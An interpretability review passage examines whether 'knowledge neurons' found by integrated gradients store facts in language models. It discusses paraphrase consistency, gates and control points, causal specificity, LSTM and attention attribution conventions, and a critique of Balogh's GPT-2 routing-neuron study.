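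If a fact sits in a few neurons, then different wordings of the question should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They selected neurons separately for each wording and then calculated a consistency score:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons selected for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons selected for any wording}}$$

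In one of their examples, about the mayor Christoph Ahlhaus, changing "has the position of" to "holds the position of" produced a different set of neurons. Chen and colleagues classified a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three localisation methods they tried, compared with 42% in GPT-2. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement is not very strong evidence. The percentages also depend on the threshold, but the mean score across all facts does not. For Dai and colleagues' method, the averages Chen and colleagues report imply a mean of only about 5% in LLaMA3-8b and 13% in GPT-2.

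However, the score can be low even when the procedure selects some of the same neurons for every wording. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and the procedure selects the same four neurons for all of them, plus ten others that are different each time. The score would be 4 out of 94, or about 4%. Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter is meant to remove the neurons that change with the wording, but Chen and colleagues measured consistency without it.

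Their editing experiment is more convincing because this kind of noise can't explain its results. They erased the neurons selected for one wording and then asked the question in other words. If those neurons had included a stable group that stored the fact regardless of wording, the erasure should have carried over to the other wordings. For inconsistent facts, it carried over to only 4% of them in LLaMA3-8b, 9% in GPT-2 and 11% in LLaMA2-7b. Erasing every neuron selected for any wording raised this to 40% in LLaMA3-8b, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on general text.

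Chen and colleagues conclude that, for these facts, knowledge neurons are specific to the query rather than to the fact. They suggest that attention determines which neurons a query uses. When they suppressed the attention scores at the most-attended positions, the query's own knowledge neurons became less active and the right answer became less probable, while random neurons and the neurons for other wordings changed little. This fits the view of attention heads as address carriers, but it does not show whether the neurons they activate supply the answer or only pass something on.

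As a partial remedy, they scored each neuron by its average score across wordings minus a penalty for how much that score varied. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the effect of erasing the neurons chosen this way carried over to 30% of other wordings, and perplexity rose by only 9%. So even these facts seem to have some neurons that matter across wordings, and selecting from a single prompt mostly misses them.

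In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already used the same idea to defend knowledge neurons. They averaged over wordings in seven languages, again with a penalty for variation. They also replaced the zero baseline, arguing that a neuron with zero activation can still carry information. They computed their baseline by running the prompt with one token at a time swapped for an uninformative one. In LLaMA3-8b, erasing the selected neurons had the intended effect on 68% of the edited facts across languages, compared with 41% for random neurons.

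Huang and colleagues reported higher consistency. They tested 1,000 facts, each in five wordings, and found that the neurons selected for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% in GPT-J (their introduction gives 27.5%). They treat this as a failure, since the same fact should give the same neurons. But the procedure picked about 15 neurons per prompt out of hundreds of thousands, so chance overlap would be close to zero. The result is evidence that a fact doesn't have a fixed set of neurons, but not that neurons and facts are unconnected.

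### Effects on other facts

The paraphrase filter removes neurons that depend on a prompt's wording, but it does not ensure that the remaining neurons are specific to one fact. A neuron that is active on every prompt would pass the filter.

In BERT, the low overlap between relations is evidence against neurons that the procedure selects for every fact. If there were even one, any two facts would share at least one neuron, but facts of different relations shared only 0.09 on average. BERT does seem to have neurons that are active on almost everything, since choosing by activation gave an overlap of 1.92, but selection by IG score excluded them. This result does not necessarily hold for other models. In GPT-2, Balogh found the same neurons near the top of the ranking for nearly every prompt.

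Facts of the same relation are less distinct, with 1.23 neurons in common, about 30% of the total. If a neuron is active for both Ireland and France, the vector it adds to the residual stream has the same direction in both cases, though its length may differ. Such a neuron might well favour capital cities over other words, but it can't favour Dublin in one case and Paris in the other.

Other evidence suggests that high-scoring neurons serve more than one purpose. *GKnow* (2026) uses the same 20-step scores to identify the 100 highest-scoring neurons for prompts where gender is a matter of fact and the 100 highest-scoring for prompts that invite a stereotype. The two sets overlap heavily, so removing the "bias" neurons would risk damaging correct knowledge about gender.

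The evidence from editing is harder to interpret because two studies report very different results. Cao and colleagues found that, on average, only 7% to 10% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same after an erasure. Taken literally, this means that erasing one fact changed the answers to about nine in ten unrelated questions. But Chen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report 80% to 90% on the same measure for similar edits to LLaMA3-8b. The two studies probably differ in how they calculated the measure or in how many neurons they erased, and it would be unwise to rely on either figure alone.

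Huang and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to general capabilities rather than individual facts. They averaged IG scores over a whole dataset, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, and kept the neurons whose averages stood out. When they split GSM8K in half and selected neurons using each half, the two sets overlapped by 96.42% in Llama2-7B. They contrast this with the 37.3% for individual facts, but the comparison is unfair because averages over hundreds of prompts will agree more closely than scores from single prompts, whatever the neurons do. A neuron that is active on all text would also turn up in both halves.

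It is also doubtful that these neurons are specific to particular capabilities. In Llama2-7B, erasing the neurons found on the maths problems lowered accuracy at classifying emotions by 16 points, while erasing those found on the emotion data lowered it by 14. Erasing the maths neurons also lowered the model's score on film reviews by 37 points. (Its accuracy on GSM8K was already zero, so the erasure could not show any effect on maths.) Huang and colleagues attribute the losses on other tasks to abilities that the tasks share, such as reading comprehension. The results would look the same if many of the neurons were control points that affect most of the model's outputs. Erasing random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons clearly matter for something, but the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

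### From specific effects to storage

If a neuron had a large effect on one fact, in every wording, and on nothing else, would it store that fact? Writers on the subject tend to move between saying that a component influences a fact and saying that it stores the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes localisation as finding where knowledge is "most decodable or most causally influential", but in the same passage it describes localisation for knowledge editing as identifying the MLP blocks that store the knowledge.

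The fact edits by Dai and colleagues do not directly show that the edited neurons stored the facts, even though changing their weights changed the model's answers. The edits wrote the new answer into the weights at eight times its normal strength, so any neuron active on the prompt would push the model towards that answer, whatever its weights contained before. Edits to random neurons failed, but many random neurons are barely active on a given prompt, so changing their output weights has little effect. A better control would have edited neurons that were just as active but had low attribution scores.

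Niu and colleagues object that the procedure does not pick out knowledge. It localises grammar to a few neurons as sharply as it localises facts, and in the same layers. The plural neuron does not match the rules of grammar exactly, either. Zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually accompanies plurals but can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", tendencies for certain words to appear together, which they do not consider knowledge.

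One can accept the experiment without accepting their view of knowledge. A rule of grammar could be stored in weights just as a capital city could, so finding grammar neurons doesn't show that fact neurons store nothing. But the plural neuron does show that the procedure can return a neuron whose weights contain something broader than the item being tested. Its weights seem to favour many words that go with plural nouns, and "those" before "horses" is just one case. A knowledge neuron for Dublin could similarly favour city names, or words that often appear near "Ireland", and it would still get a high score.

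In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) provide something close to a counterexample to premise 4. They looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and chose the neuron whose activation at the name was most consistently far from its usual value. They did not use integrated gradients. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the neurons they found for 200 well-known subjects were in the first six of 28 layers.

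These neurons have strong and specific effects. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The Obama neuron also usually responded to misspellings of his name. For 131 of the 200 subjects, suppressing the subject's neuron specifically damaged recall of that subject.

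They also tried the reverse. They took 109 questions that the model could answer, replaced the subject's name with "X", and gave X the internal representation of an average subject. A correct answer then appeared among the model's five most likely next tokens 1.8% of the time. Activating the right subject's neuron raised this to 63.3%, while activating another subject's neuron left it at 1.8%. The 63.3% is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the activation strength separately for each subject.

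The Obama neuron adds much the same vector whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace, so later components have to supply "Michelle" in one case and "Hawaii" in the other. Effects like these therefore don't prove that the neuron stores the facts about his wife, birthplace and party. Yona and colleagues themselves say that the neurons "gate access to distributed factual circuits", which makes them address carriers in the terms used here. They found weaker and less consistent effects in the other model families they tested, so this may not be how most models look up a subject.

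## The control-point problem: how gates earn high scores

The Obama neuron strongly affects answers about Obama because later components depend on it to look up facts about him. Other components affect answers just as strongly for different reasons, such as letting a signal through or making a competing word less likely. An attribution score doesn't distinguish these cases. In small examples we can work out exactly why, but we first need precise names for what a component might be doing.

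### Five roles

Some heads in the last layer of GPT-2 Small are control points because they lower the probability of the correct capital without carrying any information about which capital is correct.

A gate is a control point that multiplies or switches a signal supplied by other components. Many recent transformers, including Llama and OLMo, have gates inside their MLPs. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026) explain in *GLUScope*, each neuron in such a model adds this vector to the residual stream:

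$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\;(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the Swish factor is close to zero, so the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the value of the signal $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. When $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is positive, the signal passes through.

A suppressor changes an answer's probability by lowering or raising competing answers. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B seems to do this. Its output weights nearly align with the direction for the word "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate input is positive and its signal is negative, so it writes the reverse of "again" and lowers that word's logit. It does this most strongly just before words like "meanwhile", "instead" and "later", where "again" would be a competitor. This interpretation is inferred from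 the weights and signs, since Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious connection between those words and "again". On other prompts, the neuron promotes "again", for example after "once".

The layer 9 head in GPT-2 Small that copies "France" to the end of the prompt is an address carrier, because its output determines which capital later components look up. It is also a partial content store, since its weights supply some of the capitals. Clearer examples of content stores are harder to find.

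### Switches and dials

The philosopher James Woodward uses a radio to distinguish two ways of being a cause. Its on/off switch and tuning dial both affect what we hear. The switch has a large influence, because turning it off silences the radio, but it has little specificity, because it can't select one station over another. The dial selects the station, provided the radio is on.

In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues propose a way to quantify specificity. We set the cause at random and calculate how many bits of information its state gives about the effect. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

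Bourrat (2019) works this out in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* for a radio with eight stations, where all positions of the switch and the dial are equally likely. The radio is then silent half the time and plays each station one sixteenth of the time. The switch has a specificity of 1 bit and the dial 1.5 bits. The difference is small because the dial has no effect half the time.

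More generally, if the radio is on for a fraction $p$ of the time and has $n$ stations,

$$I_{\text{dial}} = p \log_2 n, \qquad I_{\text{switch}} = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the eight-station radio is on 90% of the time, the dial has 2.7 bits of specificity and the switch has only 0.47. If the radio is always on, the dial has 3 bits and the switch has 0. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined until we say how often the cause takes each of its states.

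The same applies to components in a network. Suppose a component is fully active on every question about capitals. We then can't predict from its state which capital the model will name, even if the model can't name any of them without that component. If we also include prompts about soup, we can use the state to distinguish questions about capitals from the other prompts.

An attribution score comes from a single prompt and depends on the actual state and the baseline. This is like comparing a radio that is playing one station with a radio that is off. The comparison doesn't show what else the radio could have played.

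### A gate that multiplies its signals

Let $y$ be the logit of "Paris", and suppose that it is the product of a gate and the sum of ten signals:

$$y = g\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10})$$

On our prompt, $g = 1$ and each signal is 0.4, so $y = 4$.

To calculate the IG scores from a baseline of zero, we scale everything together, so that at each point on the path the gate is $\alpha$ and each signal is $0.4\alpha$. The gradient with respect to the gate is the sum of the signals, $4\alpha$. The gradient with respect to any one signal is the gate, $\alpha$. So

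$$\text{IG}_g = 1 \times \int_0^1 4\alpha\, d\alpha = 2.0, \qquad \text{IG}_{s_i} = 0.4 \times \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.2$$

The scores add up to $2.0 + 10 \times 0.2 = 4$, as completeness requires. The gate scores ten times as much as any one signal because there are ten signals. If we scored the signals as one group, they would get 2.0, the same as the gate.

We can check these scores by ablation. Setting the gate to zero lowers $y$ from 4 to 0, a drop of 4.0. Setting one signal to zero lowers it to 3.6, a drop of 0.4. These drops are twice as large as the IG scores, but the ranking and the ratio are the same. Agreement between IG and ablation therefore isn't independent evidence that the gate stores anything.

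The choice of path affects the size of the scores. Suppose the gate and the signals are in different layers and we scale one layer at a time, as Dai and colleagues probably did. The signals then keep their full values while we scale up the gate. The gate gets 4.0 and each signal gets 0.4, the same as with ablation.

The scores on the France prompt are the same whether the information about France comes from the signals or from the gate. In the first case, the gate is 1 on every prompt, and the ten signals promote "Paris" only when the prompt is about France. In the second case, the signals are the same on every prompt, and the gate distinguishes France from Germany by opening only for France.

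A gate doesn't always get the highest score. Suppose one signal is 5 and the other nine add up to −4, so that $y = 1$. The gate then scores 0.5, while the large signal scores 2.5. The gate has an advantage when its signals mostly have the same sign, because it gets half of their total, while each signal gets half of its own contribution.

### A gate that opens at a threshold

Many gates are closer to a switch than to a volume knob. Suppose a gate is shut until its input $g$ reaches a threshold $\theta$ and then lets the whole signal $s$ through:

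$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g < \theta \\ s & \text{if } g \geq \theta \end{cases}$$

Write $\bar g$ and $\bar s$ for the actual values on the prompt, with $\bar g$ above the threshold. On the joint path from zero, the gate opens when $\alpha \bar g = \theta$, which is at the fraction $t = \theta / \bar g$ of the way along. Before that point, the output is 0. At that point, the signal has reached $t\bar s$, so the output jumps from 0 to $t\bar s$. This jump happens because the gate opens, so the gate gets the credit for it. From then on, the gate makes no further difference, and the signal raises the output from $t\bar s$ to $\bar s$. (A sudden jump has no gradient, so strictly speaking these are the limits for gates that open ever more steeply.) The result is

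$$\text{IG}_g = t\,\bar s, \qquad \text{IG}_s = (1 - t)\,\bar s$$

With a signal of 4, the scores for an early and a late opening are as follows.

| Gate opens at | IG of gate | IG of signal | Drop from zeroing the gate | Drop from zeroing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0.1$ | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| $t = 0.9$ | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |

The two networks behave identically on the prompt. In both, the gate is open, the output is 4, and removing either part removes the whole output. They differ only in where on the path the gate opened, which is unrelated to what either part stores.

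Oddly, the gate's score also falls as a prompt activates it more strongly. With a threshold of 0.9, a prompt that brings the gate's input to 1 opens the gate at $t = 0.9$, and the gate gets 90% of the credit. A prompt that brings the input to 9 opens the gate at $t = 0.1$, and the gate gets 10%.

If the signal consists of ten equal parts, as in the previous example, the gate outscores each part when $t$ is above 1/11. At $t = 0.9$, it scores 90 times as high as each part.

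Steep gates also cause numerical errors. Suppose the gate opens linearly between $\alpha = 0.895$ and $\alpha = 0.905$, and we use 20 evenly spaced steps. One step falls at 0.90, where the gradient is very large, and the gate gets a score of 18 instead of 3.6. If the gate opens between 0.91 and 0.92 instead, no step falls in that range, and the gate gets a score of 0. We can detect both errors by checking whether the scores add up to the change in the output.

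### Dividing the credit for a product

In a sum, each term gets credit for the amount it adds. A gate $g$ instead multiplies another value $s$ to give the output $y = g s$. Removing either factor removes the whole output, and no measurement on the network can determine how to divide the credit between them.

We can see this by changing the path. If we raise the gate first, while the signal is zero, the output doesn't change. Raising the signal afterwards then produces the whole output, so the signal gets all the credit. If we raise the signal first, the gate gets it all. To get anything in between, we can let the gate rise as $\alpha^a$ and the signal as $\alpha^b$. The gate's share is then

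$$\int_0^1 \alpha^b \cdot a\,\alpha^{a-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The factor that moves later gets more of the credit. All of these divisions satisfy completeness. IG uses $a = b = 1$, so each factor gets half.

The product $gs$ stays the same when we swap $g$ and $s$, so one might appeal to the symmetry axiom to defend the equal split. But this symmetry also means we can't identify the gate from the formula alone. If we think a gate deserves different treatment, we need information from outside the formula to distinguish it.

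Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, do this for an older kind of language network. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory $c$, which it updates at each step by

$$c_t = i_t\, z_t + f_t\, c_{t-1}$$

Here $z_t$ is the new signal. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays. Both gates lie between 0 and 1.

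Layer-wise relevance propagation scores the words by working backwards from the output. At each step, it divides a component's score among that component's inputs so that the total stays the same. When a gate multiplies a signal, the rule used here, which dates from 2017, assigns the whole score to the signal and none to the gate. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes the gate as the factor that has passed through a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

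Arras and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. First, the designers of the LSTM meant its gates to control the flow of information, "but not to be information themselves". The second reason is mathematical. Arras and colleagues explain a product by comparing it with the nearest point at which it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the nearest such point leaves the gate unchanged and sets the signal to zero. Because the gate doesn't change, it gets no credit. In integrated gradients, this amounts to choosing a baseline in which the gate is already open.

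They tested the rule on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and removed up to five words from each, in order of their scores. If the scores are good, removing the top words should quickly lower accuracy on sentences the network classified correctly. The rule that gives the gate nothing did about as well as scoring each word by removing it. Giving the gate half, or a share in proportion to the size of its input, did barely better than removing words at random.

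*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also cites evidence that relevance propagation works poorly on LSTMs when it includes the gates.

But the half rule has done well in newer networks. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses it for the gates in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the gated MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, as part of RelP, a method that outperformed integrated gradients in almost all of the paper's comparisons. One possible reason is that an LSTM gate is always positive, so the signal alone determines whether the product pushes the output up or down. In a gated MLP, either factor can be negative, so it is less clear which one is the gate, and an equal split is more reasonable.

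The LSTM test is good evidence that the rule finds words that matter for sentiment. The test scored words rather than gates, so it isn't evidence that gates carry no information. The rule also gives a word no credit for closing a forget gate and wiping out what came before, even if that is the word's only effect.

Arras and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in another experiment. They wanted a task where the right scores were known in advance, so they had the network add two numbers from a sequence. In the usual version of this task, markers show which two numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it was unclear how much credit a marker should get. A marker is an address carrier, and even complete knowledge of the task didn't determine its score.

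### Holding attention fixed

Attention heads also multiply. The weights in a head's weighted sum, known as its attention pattern, work as gates on what the head copies.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic treat these gates as constants. They train a second network to stand in for a model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. To make these contributions add up exactly, they freeze the attention patterns at the values they take on that prompt.

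Applied to the example with ten signals, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Gate | Each signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from zero, everything scaled together | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Zero ablation | 4.0 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Relevance propagation, half to the gate | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Relevance propagation, nothing to the gate | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Gate held fixed, as in an attribution graph | no score | 0.4 | 4.0 |

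Freezing the attention patterns leaves out whatever determined them. For example, Ameisen and colleagues study the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. Their explanation is that "National" works mainly by affecting where the heads attend. They acknowledge that the graphs show what information moved between positions but not why.

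Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In their example, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model copied that word rather than another.

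To find out, they break down the attention score, the number that determines how strongly one position attends to another before the softmax. It depends on the vector $x_q$ at the position that is reading and the vector $x_k$ at the position it might read from. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out constant and error terms,

$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^\top W u_j\right)$$

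where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their directions, and $W$ is the head's own matrix. Each term is again a product. Kamath and colleagues don't divide its credit between the two features. They list the pair together, which avoids the need for a convention.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, one of the important features marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When this feature was removed only from the attention-score calculation in the copying heads, leaving what those heads would copy unchanged, the model stopped saying "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. So the feature selects which word the heads copy, and the word itself comes from the prompt.

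Their method doesn't fully explain attention patterns either. Positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to one word because other words scored low, and the researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) developed another method for finding the reasons behind a head's attention.

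A multiple-choice question shows the problem with frozen attention even more clearly. Given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865 for the year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The original graph shows the letter "B" passing from the prompt to the answer. Kamath and colleagues found that the responsible heads attend to option B because a "correct answer" feature is active there. To test this, they weakened the feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and they take the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation.

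Here the model's knowledge of history affects the answer through the attention pattern. The letter that the heads copy is in the prompt, and copying it doesn't require knowing when the war ended. A graph that holds attention fixed therefore attributes the answer to the letter and omits the step where the model used the stored fact. Whatever controls a gate can carry knowledge.

### Is a high score for a gate an error?

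One could object that there is nothing wrong with giving a gate a high score. In the example with ten signals, the gate controls the whole output, and its score reflects that.

A gate's high score correctly reflects its influence, and sometimes influence is what we care about. Closing a gate may be a good way to stop a model from answering a certain kind of question. But it doesn't remove a fact, because it leaves the weights that supply the answer unchanged. The answer can return if further training reopens the gate or if another route bypasses it. Closing the gate may also block many other answers that pass through it.

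Biologists similarly distinguish permissive causes, which allow something to happen, from instructive causes, which shape what happens. Bourrat quotes an example from a textbook on developmental biology. The book could not exist without its printer, but the reviewers persuaded the author to change what it said. To find out where a sentence in the book came from, we would ask the author or the reviewers, even though the printer had more influence on whether we could read it.

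*Causal selection in context* (2025) describes accounts on which preferring one kind of cause isn't arbitrary, because properties like specificity are general ways in which causal relationships differ, not just reflections of what a particular scientist finds interesting. The case for caring about specificity is strong when the question is about storage, since a stored fact has to make a difference between the right answer and the wrong ones. A gate's high score correctly measures its influence, but it is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of storage.

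### Neurons that are part gate, part content

A harder objection is that real components don't divide neatly into gates and contents. An MLP neuron's activation varies with the prompt and works like a gate on its output weights, which are content. The neuron's score combines both. If its direct effect on the "Paris" logit is its activation times the match between its output weights and "Paris", a high score could come from a strong activation and a weak match, or the reverse.

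In a gated MLP, a neuron's output depends on two varying factors as well as its output weights. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B writes along one fixed direction. The signs of the two factors determine whether it adds or subtracts that direction, and the size of its activation determines by how much.

A component's role can also depend on the question. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state when the model answers a question about that state's capital. If we ask which state Dallas is in, such neurons may supply the answer, which would make their weights a content store. If we ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they supply "Texas" only as the address for the next lookup.

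Even in the radio example, the difference between the switch and the dial is a matter of degree. With four stations instead of eight, the dial has a specificity of 1 bit, the same as the switch. Bourrat adds a second measure, of how close the relationship comes to having one state of the cause for each state of the effect. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no relationship. With eight stations, the switch scores 0.6 and the dial 0.625, so the switch is slightly closer to one-to-one. With 16 stations, the dial is closer, at 0.6 compared with 0.67 for the switch. He concludes that the distinction loses its appeal when the dial has fewer than about ten positions.

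The objection therefore seems correct, and it would be a mistake to sort every neuron into one of the five roles. But the attribution score still doesn't measure storage, because it doesn't track the degree of specificity either. Suppose we ask about eight countries equally often, and compare three networks that all have a gate of 1 and signals adding up to 4 on the France prompt. In the first, the gate is 1 for all eight countries, so it carries no information about which country we asked about. In the second, it is open for France and shut for the other seven, which gives 0.54 bits. In the third, it has a different value for each country, which gives the full 3 bits. On the France prompt, IG from a zero baseline gives the gate 2.0 in all three networks. To tell them apart, we would have to look at prompts about other countries, for instance by using one of those prompts as the baseline.

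## The GPT-2 study that called high-scoring neurons control points

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh compared high-scoring neurons across prompts in the MLP of layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small. He concluded that the MLP's knowledge neurons are "highway signs, not warehouses", meaning that changing them can redirect the model's output even though they don't store the information it draws on. The paper is a single-author preprint from April 2026 and builds on one he released in March.

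### The 27 routing neurons

In his March paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) asked when the last MLP does something more complicated than a linear map. He used 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to fit the linear map that best predicted the MLP's output from its input. He then compared the quarter of tokens where this prediction was most accurate with the 5% where it was least accurate. One neuron, N2123, was active on 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. Seven others were active on 75% to 99% of the first group but only 16% to 26% of the second.

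He calls the seven "consensus neurons" and N2123 the "exception handler". N2123 was active 94.7% of the time when none of the seven was active and 0.5% of the time when all seven were, a difference of 94.2 points. In 1,000 random draws, each of one rarely active neuron and seven often active ones, the largest difference was 53.5 points. But he had picked his eight neurons for being the most extreme of 3,072, and the random draws involved no such selection, so this test is too easy to pass.

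In April, Balogh added 19 neurons, which he sorted by how often they were active when N2123 was strongly active.

| Group | Neurons | Active when N2123 is strongly active | Role according to Balogh | Change in perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 7 | not given | each tracks one feature of ordinary text | not given |
| Core (includes N2123) | 5 | 90–100% | push towards function words such as "the" | +0.2% |
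| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | lower wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |

The two papers report different figures for how often N2123 is active. In the March paper, its activation exceeded 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens. In the April paper, it exceeded 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens, and Balogh had to raise the threshold to 1.0 to get 11.3% again. The April paper also counts negative activations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the March figure at a threshold of 1.0 was 6.2%.

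The April paper also compares how often neurons are active when N2123 is on with how often they are active overall. For 15 of the routing neurons, the two rates differ by at most 2%. For at least five of the consensus neurons, they differ by at most 4%, although in March these neurons were rarely on at the same time as N2123. The looser threshold may explain the change from March. Still, it is doubtful that the 27 neurons form one circuit organised around N2123, because many of them may be active on most text.

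### Which neurons scored highest

Balogh computed IG scores for the neurons in layer 11 on 20 factual prompts and listed the top 20 neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were routing neurons. We would expect 0.18 by chance, since 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons are routing neurons. He reports a 36.5-fold enrichment, but 7.3 divided by 0.18 is about 41. He probably rounded 0.18 to 0.2 before dividing, which gives exactly 36.5 and slightly understates the result.

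The choice of comparison matters more than the rounding. IG selects influential neurons, and Balogh concedes that routing neurons are influential by definition, so the enrichment would be lower if he compared the routing neurons with other neurons of similar influence. He puts more weight on how often the same neurons appeared. Eight neurons (N2, N611, N1611, N2044, N2173, N2460, N2600 and N2910) were each on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, even though the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au".

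These eight neurons account for most of the overlap. The 20 lists contain an average of 7.3 routing neurons each, or 146 appearances in total, and the eight neurons make up at least 8 × 16 = 128 of them. The other 19 routing neurons together appear at most 18 times, so the result mainly concerns these eight neurons rather than the whole circuit of 27.

Most of the eight neurons are active on most text. N2, for example, is active on 88% of tokens and N2460 on 86%. With a baseline of zero, such a neuron's score includes the contribution of its usual activation. If the baseline were its average activation instead, the neuron might well drop off the lists.

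The recurrence is still good evidence against treating a high score as a sign of a stored fact. A neuron that scores highly for both "Paris" and "Jupiter" is unlikely to store either. However, each list also contains about 13 neurons outside the 27, and Balogh doesn't report whether these change from prompt to prompt. If they do, some could be specific to a fact.

The test also differs from the original procedure, which searched every layer of BERT and used a paraphrase filter. That filter would probably have kept the eight neurons, since they score highly on nearly every prompt. But when Dai and colleagues edited facts, they excluded widely shared neurons, a step that would probably have removed all eight. Even before that step, facts from different relations shared almost no neurons in BERT. Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts.

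### Knockouts and transplants

Balogh then set the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero. The answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, though it should have fallen if those neurons stored the answer. It rose on 17 of the 20 prompts, by 0.3 to 24.3 points, barely changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one.

His explanation is that these neurons push the output towards function words, so removing them allows an answer already in the residual stream to reach the output. This is plausible, since Lv and colleagues independently found that the last layer suppresses correct answers in OPT-1.3B, Llama-2 7B and three sizes of GPT-2.

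But if the whole layer tends to lower the probability of correct answers, zeroing other sets of neurons might raise it too. Balogh doesn't report what happens when he zeroes random neurons, or those with the highest activations. He also doesn't separate the 7 or so routing neurons on each list from the 13 others, so we can't tell which group caused the rise.

Ablating attention heads lowered the probability by 1.4 points, and Balogh infers that knowledge arrives "through the residual stream via attention". The evidence does not fully support this inference, because by layer 11 the residual stream also contains everything the earlier MLPs have written. In the trace by Lv and colleagues, the capital overtakes the country only after the MLP of layer 10. Layer 11 could be passing on an answer that an earlier MLP helped to supply.

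The transplant experiment used five pairs of prompts about countries and their capitals. Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one prompt into the other to see whether the model would then predict the first prompt's capital. It never did, and that capital's probability changed by less than 0.02 points. He calls the experiment illustrative because it is small, but the result fits the others, since copying a neuron's activation changes little when the neuron is about equally active on both prompts.

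### Looking for facts in the last MLP

The knockout tested only the top-scoring neurons. To find out whether the rest of the MLP stores facts, Balogh took 160 fill-in-the-blank prompts from 15 categories and excluded the 27 routing neurons. He added up the outputs of the other neurons, starting with the strongest, and checked where the right answer ranked among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

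The right answer reached the top ten for 18 of the 160 prompts, and its median rank was about 1,900. The test worked best when the prompt left few options, as with "300,000 km per", where "second" ranked first. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France, and none of the 15 capitals reached the top ten. When he used the output weights without the activations, no right answer reached the top ten for any prompt.

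Balogh concludes that this MLP mostly amplifies or suppresses what is already in the residual stream. That may be right, but the test is strict. To pass, the MLP must produce the answer by itself, whereas the definition of storage in the background section requires only that its output favour the right answer over the wrong ones. An MLP could make "Paris" more likely than "Berlin" for France, and the reverse for Germany, while "Paris" still ranked below thousands of unrelated tokens.

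The layer 10 MLP would probably fail the same test. Its output puts the capital ahead of the country, but is almost unrelated to the direction of the capital. A fairer test would be to compare the MLP's outputs for different countries and check whether each output favours that country's capital.

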